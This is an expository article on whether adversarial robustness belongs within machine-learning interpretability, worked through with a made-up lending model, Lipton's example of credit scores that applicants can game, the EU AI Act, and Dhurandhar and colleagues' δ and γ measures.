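# Whether adversarial robustness should count as part of interpretability

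## What interpretability and adversarial robustness mean

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person, or a simpler model standing in for a person, can understand or use the process by which a model reaches its outputs. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model or an explanation withstands deliberate manipulation. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, but some hold that a model or explanation is fully interpretable only if it survives manipulation. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the two terms refer to, and neither has a settled meaning. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, and Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, still found no generally agreed definition.

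### Models and their explanations

A predictive model is a function that takes facts about a case, which practitioners call features, and returns a prediction. Take a made-up lender that looks at three features of each applicant: yearly income in thousands of pounds, card usage (the percentage of the card limit that the applicant has borrowed) and the number of late payments in the past year. The lender computes

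score = income − 0.5 × card usage − 15 × late payments

and approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000, card usage of 60% and one late payment scores 30 − 30 − 15 = −15, so the lender refuses.

This model passes Lipton's strictest test of transparency, which is whether a person could take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Here that takes a few seconds. The test depends on a model's size as much as its type. Lipton thinks a rule list or decision tree can grow so large that a compact neural network would be more transparent.

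Real lenders may use dozens or hundreds of features and a model that nobody can follow by hand. The alternative to a readable model is a post hoc explanation, an account of a prediction that a separate method produces afterward. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that these methods work with a model of any complexity and that the lender need not disclose the model. But most such explanations are local, meaning that they cover one decision and not the model as a whole.

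A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes additive attributions, whose numbers add up to the model's output, as the most explored kind. For the refused applicant, they could be +30 for income, −30 for card usage and −15 for the late payment. Another common attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes: +1 per thousand pounds, −0.5 per percentage point and −15 per late payment. The gradient ranks the late payment first, and the additive attribution ranks it last. Both are correct, but they measure different things, and a refused applicant who receives only one may not know which kind it is.

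A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the idea for automated decisions and used a loan as an example. The lender refused the loan at an income of £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. The made-up formula gives the same result, since 45 − 30 − 15 = 0. Cutting card usage from 60% to 30% would also have been enough.

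To choose among such changes, Wachter and colleagues search for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real applicant, f the model, y′ the score the applicant needs and d a measure of distance. Raising λ step by step forces the result towards the needed score, while d keeps the change small. They suggest adding up the changes in each feature after dividing each one by that feature's typical spread (its median absolute deviation) among all applicants. If the spread is £10,000 for income and 15 points for card usage, the income change has length 1.5 and the usage change length 2, so the applicant hears about income. With a spread of 30 points for usage, the usage change would have length 1 and the applicant would hear about that instead. Nothing about the lender's formula differs between the two cases. For this reason Wachter and colleagues recommend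 giving people several counterfactuals.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Anyone can check it for the three-feature formula, but for a large neural network there is usually no known correct explanation to compare against. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem. LIME, a widely used attribution method, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near one case and reports the linear model's weights. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, describes its aim as local fidelity, which means matching the real model near that case. Further away, the match may be poor. A completely faithful explanation would be no use, because it would have to reproduce the whole network. Schuster and Boge describe a trade-off between faithfulness and keeping an explanation short enough to grasp.

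### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) gives two conditions for the standard case: people do not notice the alteration, so the true answer stays the same, and the model's answer changes. The familiar cases are pictures in which small changes to the pixels switch the label, but researchers had already demonstrated the problem in spam filters in 2004.

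In lending, the true answer is whether the applicant would repay. Suppose the refused applicant owes £3,000 on a card with a £5,000 limit and persuades the card company to raise the limit to £10,000. Card usage falls from 60% to 30%, the score rises to zero and the lender approves, though the applicant's income and debt haven't changed. Paying off £1,500 instead would have produced the same score and also reduced the debt, but the model has no feature that distinguishes the two cases. Lipton's example of manipulated credit scores relies on limit increases of this kind.

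Wachter and colleagues observe that, with the right measure of distance, adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are both found by computing the smallest change that flips a classification. The two differ mostly in their form and in how people use them. Attacks on images tend to make tiny changes to many variables and can produce pictures unlike any real photograph, while a useful counterfactual changes a few variables and describes a person who could exist. Still, an applicant who learns that card usage of 30% would have been enough also learns which variable to change to get a different decision.

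Whether a system is robust depends on the attacker it has to withstand. A threat model specifies who attacks, what they can change, what they know and what they want. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks along these lines. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works and may only be able to submit inputs and see the results. Most credit applicants fall between the two, with a rough idea of which features count. An attacker doesn't need mathematics, either. The report cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which real attackers evaded detection by cropping, masking or blurring images, not by using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

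### What can be robust, and against whom

*A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns that "robustness", even when applied only to explanations, refers to several related but distinct measures. For lending, it helps to distinguish three objects.

| What should hold up | Attacker in lending | What the attacker changes | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
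| The model's predictions | Applicant | Their own features | Approval without becoming likelier to repay |
| The explanation, when inputs change slightly | Outsider with access to the data | Details of an applicant's file | A different explanation for the same decision |
| The explanation, when the model's owner is dishonest | Lender | The model, the explanation method, or the choice of explanation | An account that nobody can contest |

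The applicant with the raised card limit is an example of a failure of prediction robustness. In Baniecki and Biecek's notation, an input x becomes x′, and the prediction f(x′) differs from f(x).

They write an attack on the explanation through the inputs as the reverse, with f(x′) staying close to f(x) while the explanation g(f, x′) differs visibly from g(f, x). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, summarises published attacks of this form on neural networks. In lending, the attacker is harder to picture here than in the other two rows. It might be someone at a firm that supplies applicants' records, who wants an auditor to misread why the lender refuses people. But much of the worry would exist without an attacker. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, ask only that similar inputs receive similar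 explanations. Two nearly identical applicants with quite different refusal letters would have reason to complain even if nobody had tampered with their files.

Bordt and colleagues address the problem of the dishonest lender by distinguishing cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, where the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. A bank that expects a customer to contest a refusal as discriminatory has no incentive to reveal how its model works. It might build a model that makes almost the same decisions but yields more innocent-looking explanations. Or, if race affected a score, it could send only true counterfactuals about income. Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that a counterfactual that doesn't change race is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

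A model can have one of these kinds of robustness and lack another. The three-feature formula has the same gradient for every applicant, so no change to an application, however large, can alter that explanation, which is also entirely faithful. But an applicant can change the prediction with a phone call to the card company. An explanation can also be stable but false. A lender that writes "your income was too low" to everyone it refuses, whatever the reason, passes any test that compares the letters of similar applicants.

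Conversely, a model's decision can be robust to a small change in the input even though the correct explanation changes. Suppose a lender uses a small decision tree. If an applicant's oldest account is under three years old, the tree refuses anyone with a late payment; otherwise it refuses anyone with an income below £40,000. An applicant with one late payment and an income of £30,000 is refused either way, so moving the account's opening date by a month cannot change the decision. But it can change the reason from the late payment to the income, and each reason is correct on its side of the three-year line. *ExSum* (2022), a paper on getting from explanations of single predictions to an understanding of a model, also uses a decision tree to argue that when a model reaches its predictions for two similar inputs in different ways, correct explanations of them must differ too. Forcing the explanation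 to stay the same would make it less faithful.

### Component, precondition or separate property

Should adversarial robustness count as part of interpretability? The literature contains at least three answers.

One answer is that robustness is a component of interpretability, so a full measure of interpretability has to include it. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, measure interpretability by how much a procedure improves the performance of a person or a simple model, and add a term for robustness "to better capture interpretability". They also call robustness an "orthogonal" metric, which could suggest that it is separate from interpretability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the robustness of explanations a key desideratum for interpretability, which is close to calling it a component. A recent version of this answer comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*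 (2026), on a method that splits a language model into parts. The paper argues that without enough adversarial robustness, explanations of the parts no longer combine into an explanation of the whole. It adds that too strict a demand for robustness can rule out explanations that look valid, and it leaves open how much is enough.

The component answer would gain support if people understood a model better when its explanations were robust, even with nobody manipulating anything. Despite its decision tree, *ExSum* gives a reason to expect this, which is that erratic behaviour makes it harder to spot patterns that carry over between cases.

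Another answer makes robustness a precondition for relying on an explanation. A person may understand an explanation and still be wrong to act on it. Schuster and Boge argue that a single explanation method must give consistent results across relevantly similar cases before agreement between different methods can count as evidence, since several methods may agree and all be wrong. They are concerned more with luck and error than with attacks. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that the requirement depends on the purpose, and that robustness is desirable to the extent that people want explanations to reflect real patterns in the world. This answer would gain support from evidence that fragile explanations do little harm among people with shared aims, but mislead once someone has a motive to exploit them or a decision depends on their being true.

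The last answer treats robustness and interpretability as separate, desirable properties. Cresswell lists robustness and explainability as two of five aspects of trustworthy AI and examines how work on one aspect can damage another. Vassilev and colleagues report a trade-off between explainability and adversarial robustness, and write that the study of attacks is not a subset of any one characteristic of trustworthy AI. Evidence that researchers can raise either property without changing the other would support this answer.

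Neither a trade-off nor a correlation between robustness and interpretability settles whether robustness is part of interpretability. Faithfulness and brevity also trade off, yet most people would want both in a good explanation. A correlation could arise because one training method improves both properties for unrelated reasons. The answer might also differ between rows of the table. Someone could consistently hold that a credit score open to gaming is fully interpretable but a poor score, and that an explanation explains nothing if a dishonest lender can write whatever they like in it.

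## The argument from credit scores that applicants can game

### Lipton's example

The standard example for counting robustness towards interpretability is a credit score that applicants can raise without becoming safer borrowers. It comes from two paragraphs of Lipton's 2016 essay. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. According to its technical report, FICO chose the method partly for its interpretability. The features include the average age of a person's accounts, the number of late payments, the number of accounts in good standing, and the debt ratio.

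Lipton points out that applicants can change several of these features at will. They can improve their debt ratio by periodically requesting higher credit lines while spending as before. They can also open new accounts where they are likely to be accepted. FICO and the credit bureau Experian both acknowledge that people can manipulate their ratings, and even suggest guides to improving them. In Lipton's words, these strategies "do not fundamentally change one's underlying ability to pay a debt". Because people use them successfully, the score may lose its predictive power.

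The debt ratio, or utilisation, is the card usage in the made-up lender's formula. A person who owes £3,000 on a card with a £6,000 limit has a utilisation of 50%. If the card company raises the limit to £10,000, utilisation falls to 30%, although the debt is unchanged. To reach 30% under the old limit, the cardholder would have to repay £1,200.

How much a higher limit helps depends on how the score treats utilisation. *Liquid Scorecards* (Hoadley, 2000), a technical paper from FICO (then Fair Isaac), describes a traditional scorecard as a sum of step functions. The lender cuts each feature into bands, and each band earns a fixed number of points. In a logistic regression, the points add up to the logarithm of the odds of repayment. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the band up to 30% earns 0.69 points more than the band containing 50%. Suppose also that the cardholder's estimated odds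 of repaying start at 4 to 1, or 80%. Since e^0.69 is about 2, the higher limit doubles the estimated odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. A limit of £9,900 would have left utilisation at 30.3%, in the same band as 50%, so the estimate would not have changed.

The example works with any score that adds up points in a way people can follow, whether or not it was built with logistic regression. FICO's developers build scorecards with regression, optimisation and other techniques, according to *InterACT Lisbon*, a conference report on the company's website.

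The essay lists the reasons people want interpretability separately from the properties that might make a model interpretable. The credit score appears among the reasons, under "transferability", which is about whether what a model has learned still holds in new conditions. Just before it, Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, but it existed because those patients received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would receive less aggressive treatment, and the prediction would fail. Nobody attacks the model in that case, whereas the people being scored for credit change the model's inputs on purpose.

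Lipton does not include robustness to manipulation among the properties of interpretable models. The closest point there is a warning that a linear model's weights can be fragile. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the modeller includes features such as old age. But that fragility comes from the modeller's choices and does not require an attacker. Lipton does not write in the credit passage that a score is less interpretable because people can game it.

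### From a reason to a measure

Dhurandhar and colleagues cite the passage when they write that robustness to adversarial manipulation "has been pointed out as a desirable element for any measure of interpretability", and they give the credit line increases as the example. Their claim is stronger than the passage's because it turns a reason for wanting interpretability into something that a measure of interpretability should contain.

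Dhurandhar and colleagues' reading also changes what has to be robust. Lipton worries about the score itself, while they measure the performance of a target model, which is a person or a simple model that has received information from some procedure. In lending, the target model could be a loan officer. A procedure that taught the officer to favour people with utilisation below 30% would probably improve decisions about ordinary applicants, but it would help less, or do harm, with applicants who had just raised their limits. If the lesson was meant to help the officer judge borrowers, it seems fair to count both results when grading the procedure. Dhurandhar and colleagues add a reason from medicine, where a small change in a patient's record should not lead to a drastically different treatment.

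However, Dhurandhar and colleagues also think that robustness matters only because test data are incomplete. If someone could test a model on every case in its domain and found it accurate, they would not need robustness as well. For a credit score, those cases would have to include people who had raised their credit limits to improve their scores, in the proportions in which they will really apply. Data from before the trick became popular can't show those proportions. On this view, the robustness term stands in for accuracy on cases that the test set missed. It belongs in a measure of interpretability only if accuracy does, and Dhurandhar and colleagues include accuracy in their definition of interpretability.

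### The argument, premise by premise

Between them, the two papers suggest the following argument:

1. People ask for interpretability because accuracy on test data leaves out some of what they need from a model in use.
2. One of the things they need is for the model to keep working when someone manipulates its inputs.
3. Credit scores do not meet this need, since applicants can raise their scores without becoming likelier to repay.
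4. If people want interpretability in order to meet some need, then meeting that need is part of being interpretable.
5. So a credit score that applicants can game is not fully interpretable, and a measure of interpretability should include robustness.

The first three premises are close to what Lipton wrote. The fourth is in neither paper, but the conclusion does not follow without it or a similar premise.

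Lipton supports the first premise by arguing that the usual measures of performance require only the model's predictions and the true answers, so people who have both and still ask for an interpretation must want something else. This inference seems right, though limited, and it applies both to a bank that doubts its data and to an applicant who wants to contest a refusal.

The second premise, that people need models to withstand manipulation, is hard to dispute in lending, but it is less clear how interpretability helps. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) argues that when past data no longer represent the present, a lender has to adjust the model, which is difficult without knowing exactly what each feature contributes. The same applies when applicants game the score. An analyst who can see that the score divides debt by the credit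 limit can work out that a higher limit raises the score and start discounting recent increases. In that case interpretability is a means of making a model robust, and is distinct from robustness itself.

The third premise is a factual claim, and Lipton offers little evidence for it beyond the acknowledgements by FICO and Experian. The essay gives no figures for how many applicants game their scores or how much worse the predictions become. The guides are weak evidence too, since advice to pay off a balance would also belong in a guide to improving one's rating. A higher limit may also change the risk. The cardholder in the example can now borrow another £7,000 in an emergency, up from £3,000 before. That might prevent a missed payment or lead to a debt the person can't repay.

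In the version of the essay that Lipton republished in 2018, the key sentence reads "These rating-improvement strategies may fundamentally change one's underlying ability to pay a debt." Taken literally, this reverses the example, because a strategy that changes someone's ability to pay could be a genuine improvement. The next sentence still describes people as gaming the system, so a "not" was most likely lost in editing. Readers who know only the 2018 version will find the premise hard to work out.

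The damage from gaming a credit score depends on how many applicants do it. Suppose 900 people have always kept their utilisation at 30% or below, and 800 of them (89%) repay. If 100 people, 80% of whom repay, move into the same band by raising their credit limits, the band's repayment rate falls only to 88%. If 900 such people move in, 1,520 out of 1,800 repay, or 84%. This halves the band's advantage over people at 50% utilisation, of whom 80% repay, so the score still has some predictive value, but less than its points imply.

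Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, that if people want interpretability in order to meet a need, meeting that need is part of interpretability. As a general rule, this is too broad. Lipton's other reasons for wanting interpretability include fairness and the discovery of causes, so the rule would make a discriminatory model less interpretable because it was unfair, even if anyone who read the model could see that it discriminated.

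A narrower version of the premise is more plausible. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that the only way to know whether you understand something is to test yourself on a relevant task, and they compare an interpretable procedure to a teacher whose student takes a test before and after the lesson. A student who can solve the practice problems but fails when the numbers change hasn't learned much. If interpretability is about understanding, and understanding has to carry over to new cases, then some kind of robustness seems to be part of interpretability.

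A loan officer who has learned the scorecard can predict that it will award more points to an applicant who has just raised a credit limit. The officer's understanding of the model still holds in this case, but the officer's understanding of who repays does not. This is a reason to call the score less interpretable only if "interpretability" means what a person learns about borrowers, rather than a grasp of the model. The component answer follows quite naturally from that usage. Much of the dispute between the component answer and the view that robustness is a separate property seems to be about which of these the word should mean.

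### A readable score that people can game

The main example used to argue that robustness is a component of interpretability is awkward for that view, because the model that fails is readable. FICO chose the method partly for its interpretability, and nobody in Lipton's story misunderstands the score, least of all the applicant who raises a credit limit to improve it. A defender can reply that interpretability has several components and that the score is readable but not robust. That reply is consistent, but the example then no longer supports the view, because only someone who already counted robustness as a component would conclude that the score falls short on interpretability.

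If every card company stopped raising limits on request, applicants would lose an easy way to game the score, but the formula and the letters explaining refusals would stay the same. It would be strange to say that the score had become easier to understand. Yet someone who measures interpretability by how well an informed loan officer performs against manipulation would have to record an improvement in interpretability.

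Lipton attributes the gaming of credit scores to features that applicants control, and doesn't claim that being readable makes a score easier to game. Chen and colleagues point out that the calculation of a credit score is proprietary. Consumers see only short messages, such as praise for keeping usage under 30% or a warning that fewer than five open accounts can look risky. Chen and colleagues quote these two as an example of explanations that seem to contradict each other, since one encourages less credit and the other more.

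An applicant who only wants a higher score can follow both. If the person with £3,000 of debt and a £6,000 limit opens four new cards with limits of £1,100 each and leaves them unused, they have five accounts and their utilisation falls to 29%. New accounts also reduce the average age of all accounts, a drawback that Lipton does not mention. If the old card was six years old, the average drops to a little over one year. Chen and colleagues report that the length of someone's credit history makes up 15% of a FICO score and the amounts owed 30%. Payment history is the largest category, at 35%, and opening cards does not erase a late payment.

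Applicants can game a score without seeing its formula, so keeping the formula secret is only a partial defence. Publishing it would still help them, because they could see where each band begins and whether the points gained for utilisation outweigh those lost for account age. A lender that made its score easier for applicants to understand in this way would also make it easier to manipulate. This best fits the view that adversarial robustness and interpretability are separate properties. The effect also depends on who understands the score, since a formula that only the lender's analysts can read doesn't help applicants and may let the analysts find loopholes first.

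### The reply that a good score cannot be gamed

Chen and colleagues, including Cynthia Rudin, a prominent advocate of readable models, propose that lenders use fully transparent scores, and they consider the objection that applicants could game them. The objection appeals to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people target it. They answer that a credit score should move in the opposite direction to credit risk, so whatever an applicant does to raise the score should lower the risk. If it doesn't, they write, "the scoring system is not designed correctly". It may use inappropriate features or violate monotonicity, the requirement that predicted risk never falls when a risk factor rises.

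If they are right, gaming is the fault of the formula's design, not its transparency. This view has some merit. Suppose the lender replaces utilisation with debt divided by yearly income. For someone who owes £3,000 and earns £30,000, the figure is 10%, and asking the card company for a higher limit won't change it. The new formula is as easy to read as the old one and resists the trick in Lipton's example. This small example is the kind of evidence that would support the separate-property answer, because robustness changes and readability does not.

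The reply assumes, however, that the lender can find features that change only when the risk changes, which is a stronger condition than correlation with risk. Chen and colleagues trained their model on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, with a record of whether each borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years. A lender can learn from such data that people with high utilisation default more often, but not how a particular person's risk changes when they lower their utilisation by obtaining a higher limit.

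Chen and colleagues' own model uses revolving balance as a percentage of credit limit. One of the rules they extract from the model covers 700 people who had a poor external risk estimate and a revolving balance of at least 73% of their credit limit. The model predicted that all of them were high risk. Someone who owes $6,000 against limits of $8,000 is at 75% and meets the second condition. If their limits rise to $10,000, the figure falls to 60% and the rule no longer applies. The model might still predict a high risk, since it has 22 other features. But by the standard Chen and colleagues set, either a higher limit really makes people safer borrowers or their model contains an inappropriate feature.

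Monotonicity doesn't prevent this kind of gaming. The constraint ensures that the model never treats lower utilisation as riskier, whether the borrower paid off debt or raised their credit limit. The drop in utilisation therefore can't count against an honest borrower who pays off debt, but the same guarantee applies to someone who raises their limit to game the score.

Chen and colleagues' transparent model was right 73.8% of the time, against 73.2% for the best opaque model. This is good evidence that lenders need not give up accuracy for readability on this dataset. But Chen and colleagues did not test their model against applicants who try to game it, and their experiment does not show whether lenders could drop every feature that applicants can manipulate and still predict as well. Without that evidence, the claim that "no one can game a properly constructed score" is close to being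 true by definition.

### Where definitions and checklists put robustness

Definitions of interpretability often leave out robustness. *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) quotes Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". A scorecard that applicants can game easily meets this definition, which, taken at face value, makes robustness a separate property.

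Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola come closer to the component answer, at least in their wording. In a companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), they call robustness to small changes in the input a "crucial property" for generating meaningful explanations. But their two arguments are mostly about relying on an explanation. They argue that an explanation can be valid around a case only if it stays roughly constant nearby, and that a stable simple model can stand in for the complex one when someone wants to predict how the complex model will handle similar cases. Both arguments fit the view that robustness is a precondition for using an explanation beyond the single case it describes.

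They also recognise that the requirement depends on the explanation's purpose. Their example is an image classifier that relies partly on the object in the picture and partly on background noise. They think the explanation should probably include the noise if it is for a developer who is debugging the classifier and wants an exact account of what influenced it. If it is for someone who wants to understand the phenomenon as well as the model, it should concentrate on what the model uses consistently, and may even need to be more stable than the model. These two users differ much as a loan officer who understands the score differs from one who understands borrowers.

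Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's criterion would not detect the gaming of a credit score, because the score uses the credit limit in the same way for everyone, so the limit counts as a stable part of the explanation. It would instead flag the steps in a scorecard, which are harmless. The criterion divides the change in an explanation by the change in the input. In the earlier example, people at 30% and 30.1% utilisation differ by 0.69 points, which gives a ratio of 6.9 per percentage point. At 30% and 30.01% the ratio is 69, and it grows without bound as the two get closer. A correct list of points therefore looks unstable at the edge of every band. (They propose a weaker test for discrete inputs, which compares only cases in the data.) Hoadley thought these jumps unnatural for a feature with many values, and preferred a score that varies smoothly. A smooth score would do better on the stability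 test, but applicants could still raise it by phoning to ask for a higher credit limit.

To organize the many lists of this kind, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected mathematical definitions from the literature in *What Makes a Good Explanation* and sorted nearly all of them into four properties of explanations: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity (whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people). They also fit the 12 properties from an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues into the same four. Subhash and colleagues want to identify which properties matter in which contexts. They want robustness because people who wrongly assume an explanation also covers a slightly different case may make a bad decision. This makes robustness a precondition for certain uses, although its place on the list might suggest that it is a component of a good explanation.

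Subhash and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant, who needs a reasonably short list of features with no false positives, meaning that acting on the listed features should change the model's output. This test has little to do with gaming, because "Reduce your card utilisation" can pass it whether the applicant pays off debt or obtains a higher limit. They add that questions of robustness do not apply to a global explanation, which describes the whole model and so does not change from one input to another. A published scorecard is its own global explanation, so Lipton's example shows a problem with the score rather than with its explanation.

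Cresswell's more recent list separates robustness from explainability, and Cresswell bases practical advice on that separation. He advises developers to rank the aspects of trustworthiness that matter for an application, choose a measure for each, and check how every technical fix affects the others. A lender following this advice would report how well people understood its credit score separately from how well the score withstood gaming. Combining the two results into one number would hide the side effects that Cresswell wants developers to look for.

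The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also separates interpretability from robustness. It classes the credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs designed to make the model fail. A scoring system could satisfy either article and breach the other. A genuine increase in a credit limit probably would not count as an attack under Article 15, which is mainly about outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities.

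Neither article binds providers of credit-scoring systems yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the start date for this group of high-risk uses has moved back 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, but they cover matters such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and do not require an explanation of how a score works. *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year when the whole Act takes effect.

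The Act links the two requirements in one place. Article 13 requires instructions that state the level of robustness for which the provider has tested the system and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. A score can therefore be transparent in the Act's sense while having known weaknesses, provided the bank using it knows what they are.

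## Adding robustness as a second term beside accuracy

The AI Act makes robustness something to report about a system alongside its transparency, whereas Dhurandhar and three colleagues at IBM include it in the measure of interpretability itself. They grade a procedure, such as an explanation method, with two numbers. The first, δ (delta), measures how much the procedure reduces someone's errors on ordinary cases. The second, γ (gamma), measures whether it widens or narrows the gap between those errors and the person's errors on manipulated or unusual cases. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017) first proposed this in a workshop paper, *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, and *TIP* is the longer version from 2018.

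### Errors before and after an explanation

The framework grades a procedure by its effect on a target model, which could be a loan officer, a linear formula or a small decision tree. The target model doesn't have to be interpretable itself, because it only serves as a benchmark. To find δ, a researcher measures the target model's error on cases from a chosen population, gives it the information from the procedure, and measures its error on the same population again. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

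error after ≤ δ × error before

δ is 0.5 if the information halves the errors, 1 if it leaves them unchanged, and above 1 if it increases them. A procedure that satisfies the condition for 0.8 also satisfies it for 0.9, so the useful value to report is the smallest that satisfies it, which is the error with the information divided by the error without it.

Dhurandhar and colleagues require an improvement in performance because people who ask for an interpretation want one that is relevant to their task. They argue that without this requirement, anything could count as an explanation of anything else.

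They also restrict what the target model may become. After it receives the information, it must stay in its hypothesis class, the set of models of its kind. Otherwise a procedure could "explain" a neural network to a linear formula by replacing the formula with the network. Their main example is a study by Chang and Weiner that predicted people's medical costs from insurance claims. The complex model used 264 diagnosis clusters, and the target model was a linear formula with 32 broader groups. A procedure would get no credit for providing information about how pairs of diagnoses interact, because a linear formula of this kind cannot use it. Chang and Weiner's procedure selected 19 of the finer clusters to add to the formula. The average error fell from 103.64% of mean spending to 95.83%, which gives a δ of 0.925. The enlarged formula even did slightly better than the complex model, whose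 error was 96.52%.

The restriction is looser than it sounds. The new formula has 19 variables that the old one lacked, so the two belong to the same class only if the class includes every linear formula in the available variables. When the target model is a human, nobody can write down the class at all. Suppose a lender uses an accurate but opaque model to give a loan officer a list of applicants marked "approve" or "refuse". An officer who copies the list will make fewer mistakes, and δ will be low, but the officer will have learned nothing about why anyone was refused. Dhurandhar and colleagues more or less openly accept this kind of case, since they allow the procedure to be an "oracle" that produces helpful information from nowhere. Their δ measures how useful the information is to a person, who may not need to understand it to use it.

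### The condition for robustness

The second condition needs two samples. S_T is a sample of ordinary cases from the target population. S_R is a sample from what Dhurandhar and colleagues call the adversarial distribution, which might contain test cases that an attacker has altered. The quantity of interest is the extra error on S_R, and the condition compares it before and after:

(error on S_R − error on S_T) after ≤ γ × (error on S_R − error on S_T) before

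With a γ of 1, manipulation costs the target model as much accuracy as it did before. With a γ of 0.5 it costs half as much. (Some text copies of the paper have lost the minus signs, which makes the condition look like a product of errors.)

A procedure that satisfies both conditions is (δ, γ)-interpretable. Dhurandhar and colleagues call the robustness condition "an orthogonal metric", meaning a separate test with its own number. They do not add δ and γ together or give them weights, so a large gain in accuracy cannot hide a loss of robustness, but two procedures may have no clear ranking if each is better on one number.

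Their Proposition 1 describes what happens when S_R comes from the same population as S_T and the researcher knows the true errors, with no sampling noise. Write e for the target model's true error before and e′ for its error after. The condition on performance is still e′ ≤ δe. But the condition on robustness becomes

e′ − e′ ≤ γ(e − e)

or 0 ≤ 0, which is true whatever γ is. So the two-part definition reduces to δ alone. The proof also settles the question of the minus signs, because the terms would not cancel without them.

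### Two ways to train a loan officer

A made-up example shows what measuring robustness adds to accuracy. A lender is choosing between two guides, A and B, to train its loan officers. It tests officers on ordinary applicants and on applicants who have raised their credit limits to look safer.

| | Errors on ordinary applicants | Errors on gamed applications | Gap | δ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
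| Before training | 20% | 30% | 10 points | | |
| After guide A | 16% | 31% | 15 points | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| After guide B | 18% | 23% | 5 points | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Guide A might teach officers to trust low card usage, and guide B might teach them to look at total debt. A lender who looked only at δ would choose A, but the γ column shows that A makes officers rely more on a signal applicants can fake, while B makes them rely on it less.

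Which guide is better in practice depends on how many applicants game the score. If their share is s, officers trained with A err on 16 + 15s per cent of all applicants, and those trained with B on 18 + 5s per cent. The two rates are equal when s is 20 per cent, so A is better below that share and B above it. Neither δ nor γ depends on s, so a lender can see from them that there is a trade-off but not which guide to choose. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest an optional tolerance, α, within which two values of δ count as equivalent. A lender that set α at 0.1 would treat A and B as equally good on ordinary applicants and could then use γ to choose B.

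The two numbers can also diverge in real tests. In one of Dhurandhar and colleagues' own tests, δ was 0.931 and γ was 1.071. The information reduced the target model's errors by about 7%, while the difference in accuracy between the two samples rose from 0.056 to 0.060. That rise is less than half a percentage point, so the example is mild, and it could be noise unless the samples were large.

### What γ rewards

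γ is a ratio of gaps, and it ignores how high the errors are. Suppose a terrible guide leaves officers guessing, so that they are wrong about 50% of ordinary applicants and 50% of those who game the score. The gap is zero and γ is 0, the best possible value short of doing better on manipulated cases than on ordinary ones. δ is 2.5, so the pair as a whole does expose the guide as useless. But it would be wrong to read γ by itself as a measure of how well someone copes with manipulation.

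The reverse case is more troubling, because δ doesn't correct it. Guide C reduces errors to 8% on ordinary applicants and 22% on gamed applications. It beats guide B in both groups, so a lender has no reason to prefer B. Yet C has a γ of 1.4, compared with 0.5 for B, and looks fragile only because it helps so much with ordinary applicants.

Dhurandhar and colleagues mention an extension that would avoid this: calculate δ separately for several populations and keep the worst value. With ordinary and gamed applications as the two populations, the scores are 0.73 for C, 0.9 for B, 1.03 for A and 2.5 for the guide that leaves officers guessing. This ranking seems right. The extension also needs no second term, because it treats robustness as accuracy on another population. They call it a straightforward addition that they left out to keep the definition simple, and don't discuss whether it could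 replace γ.

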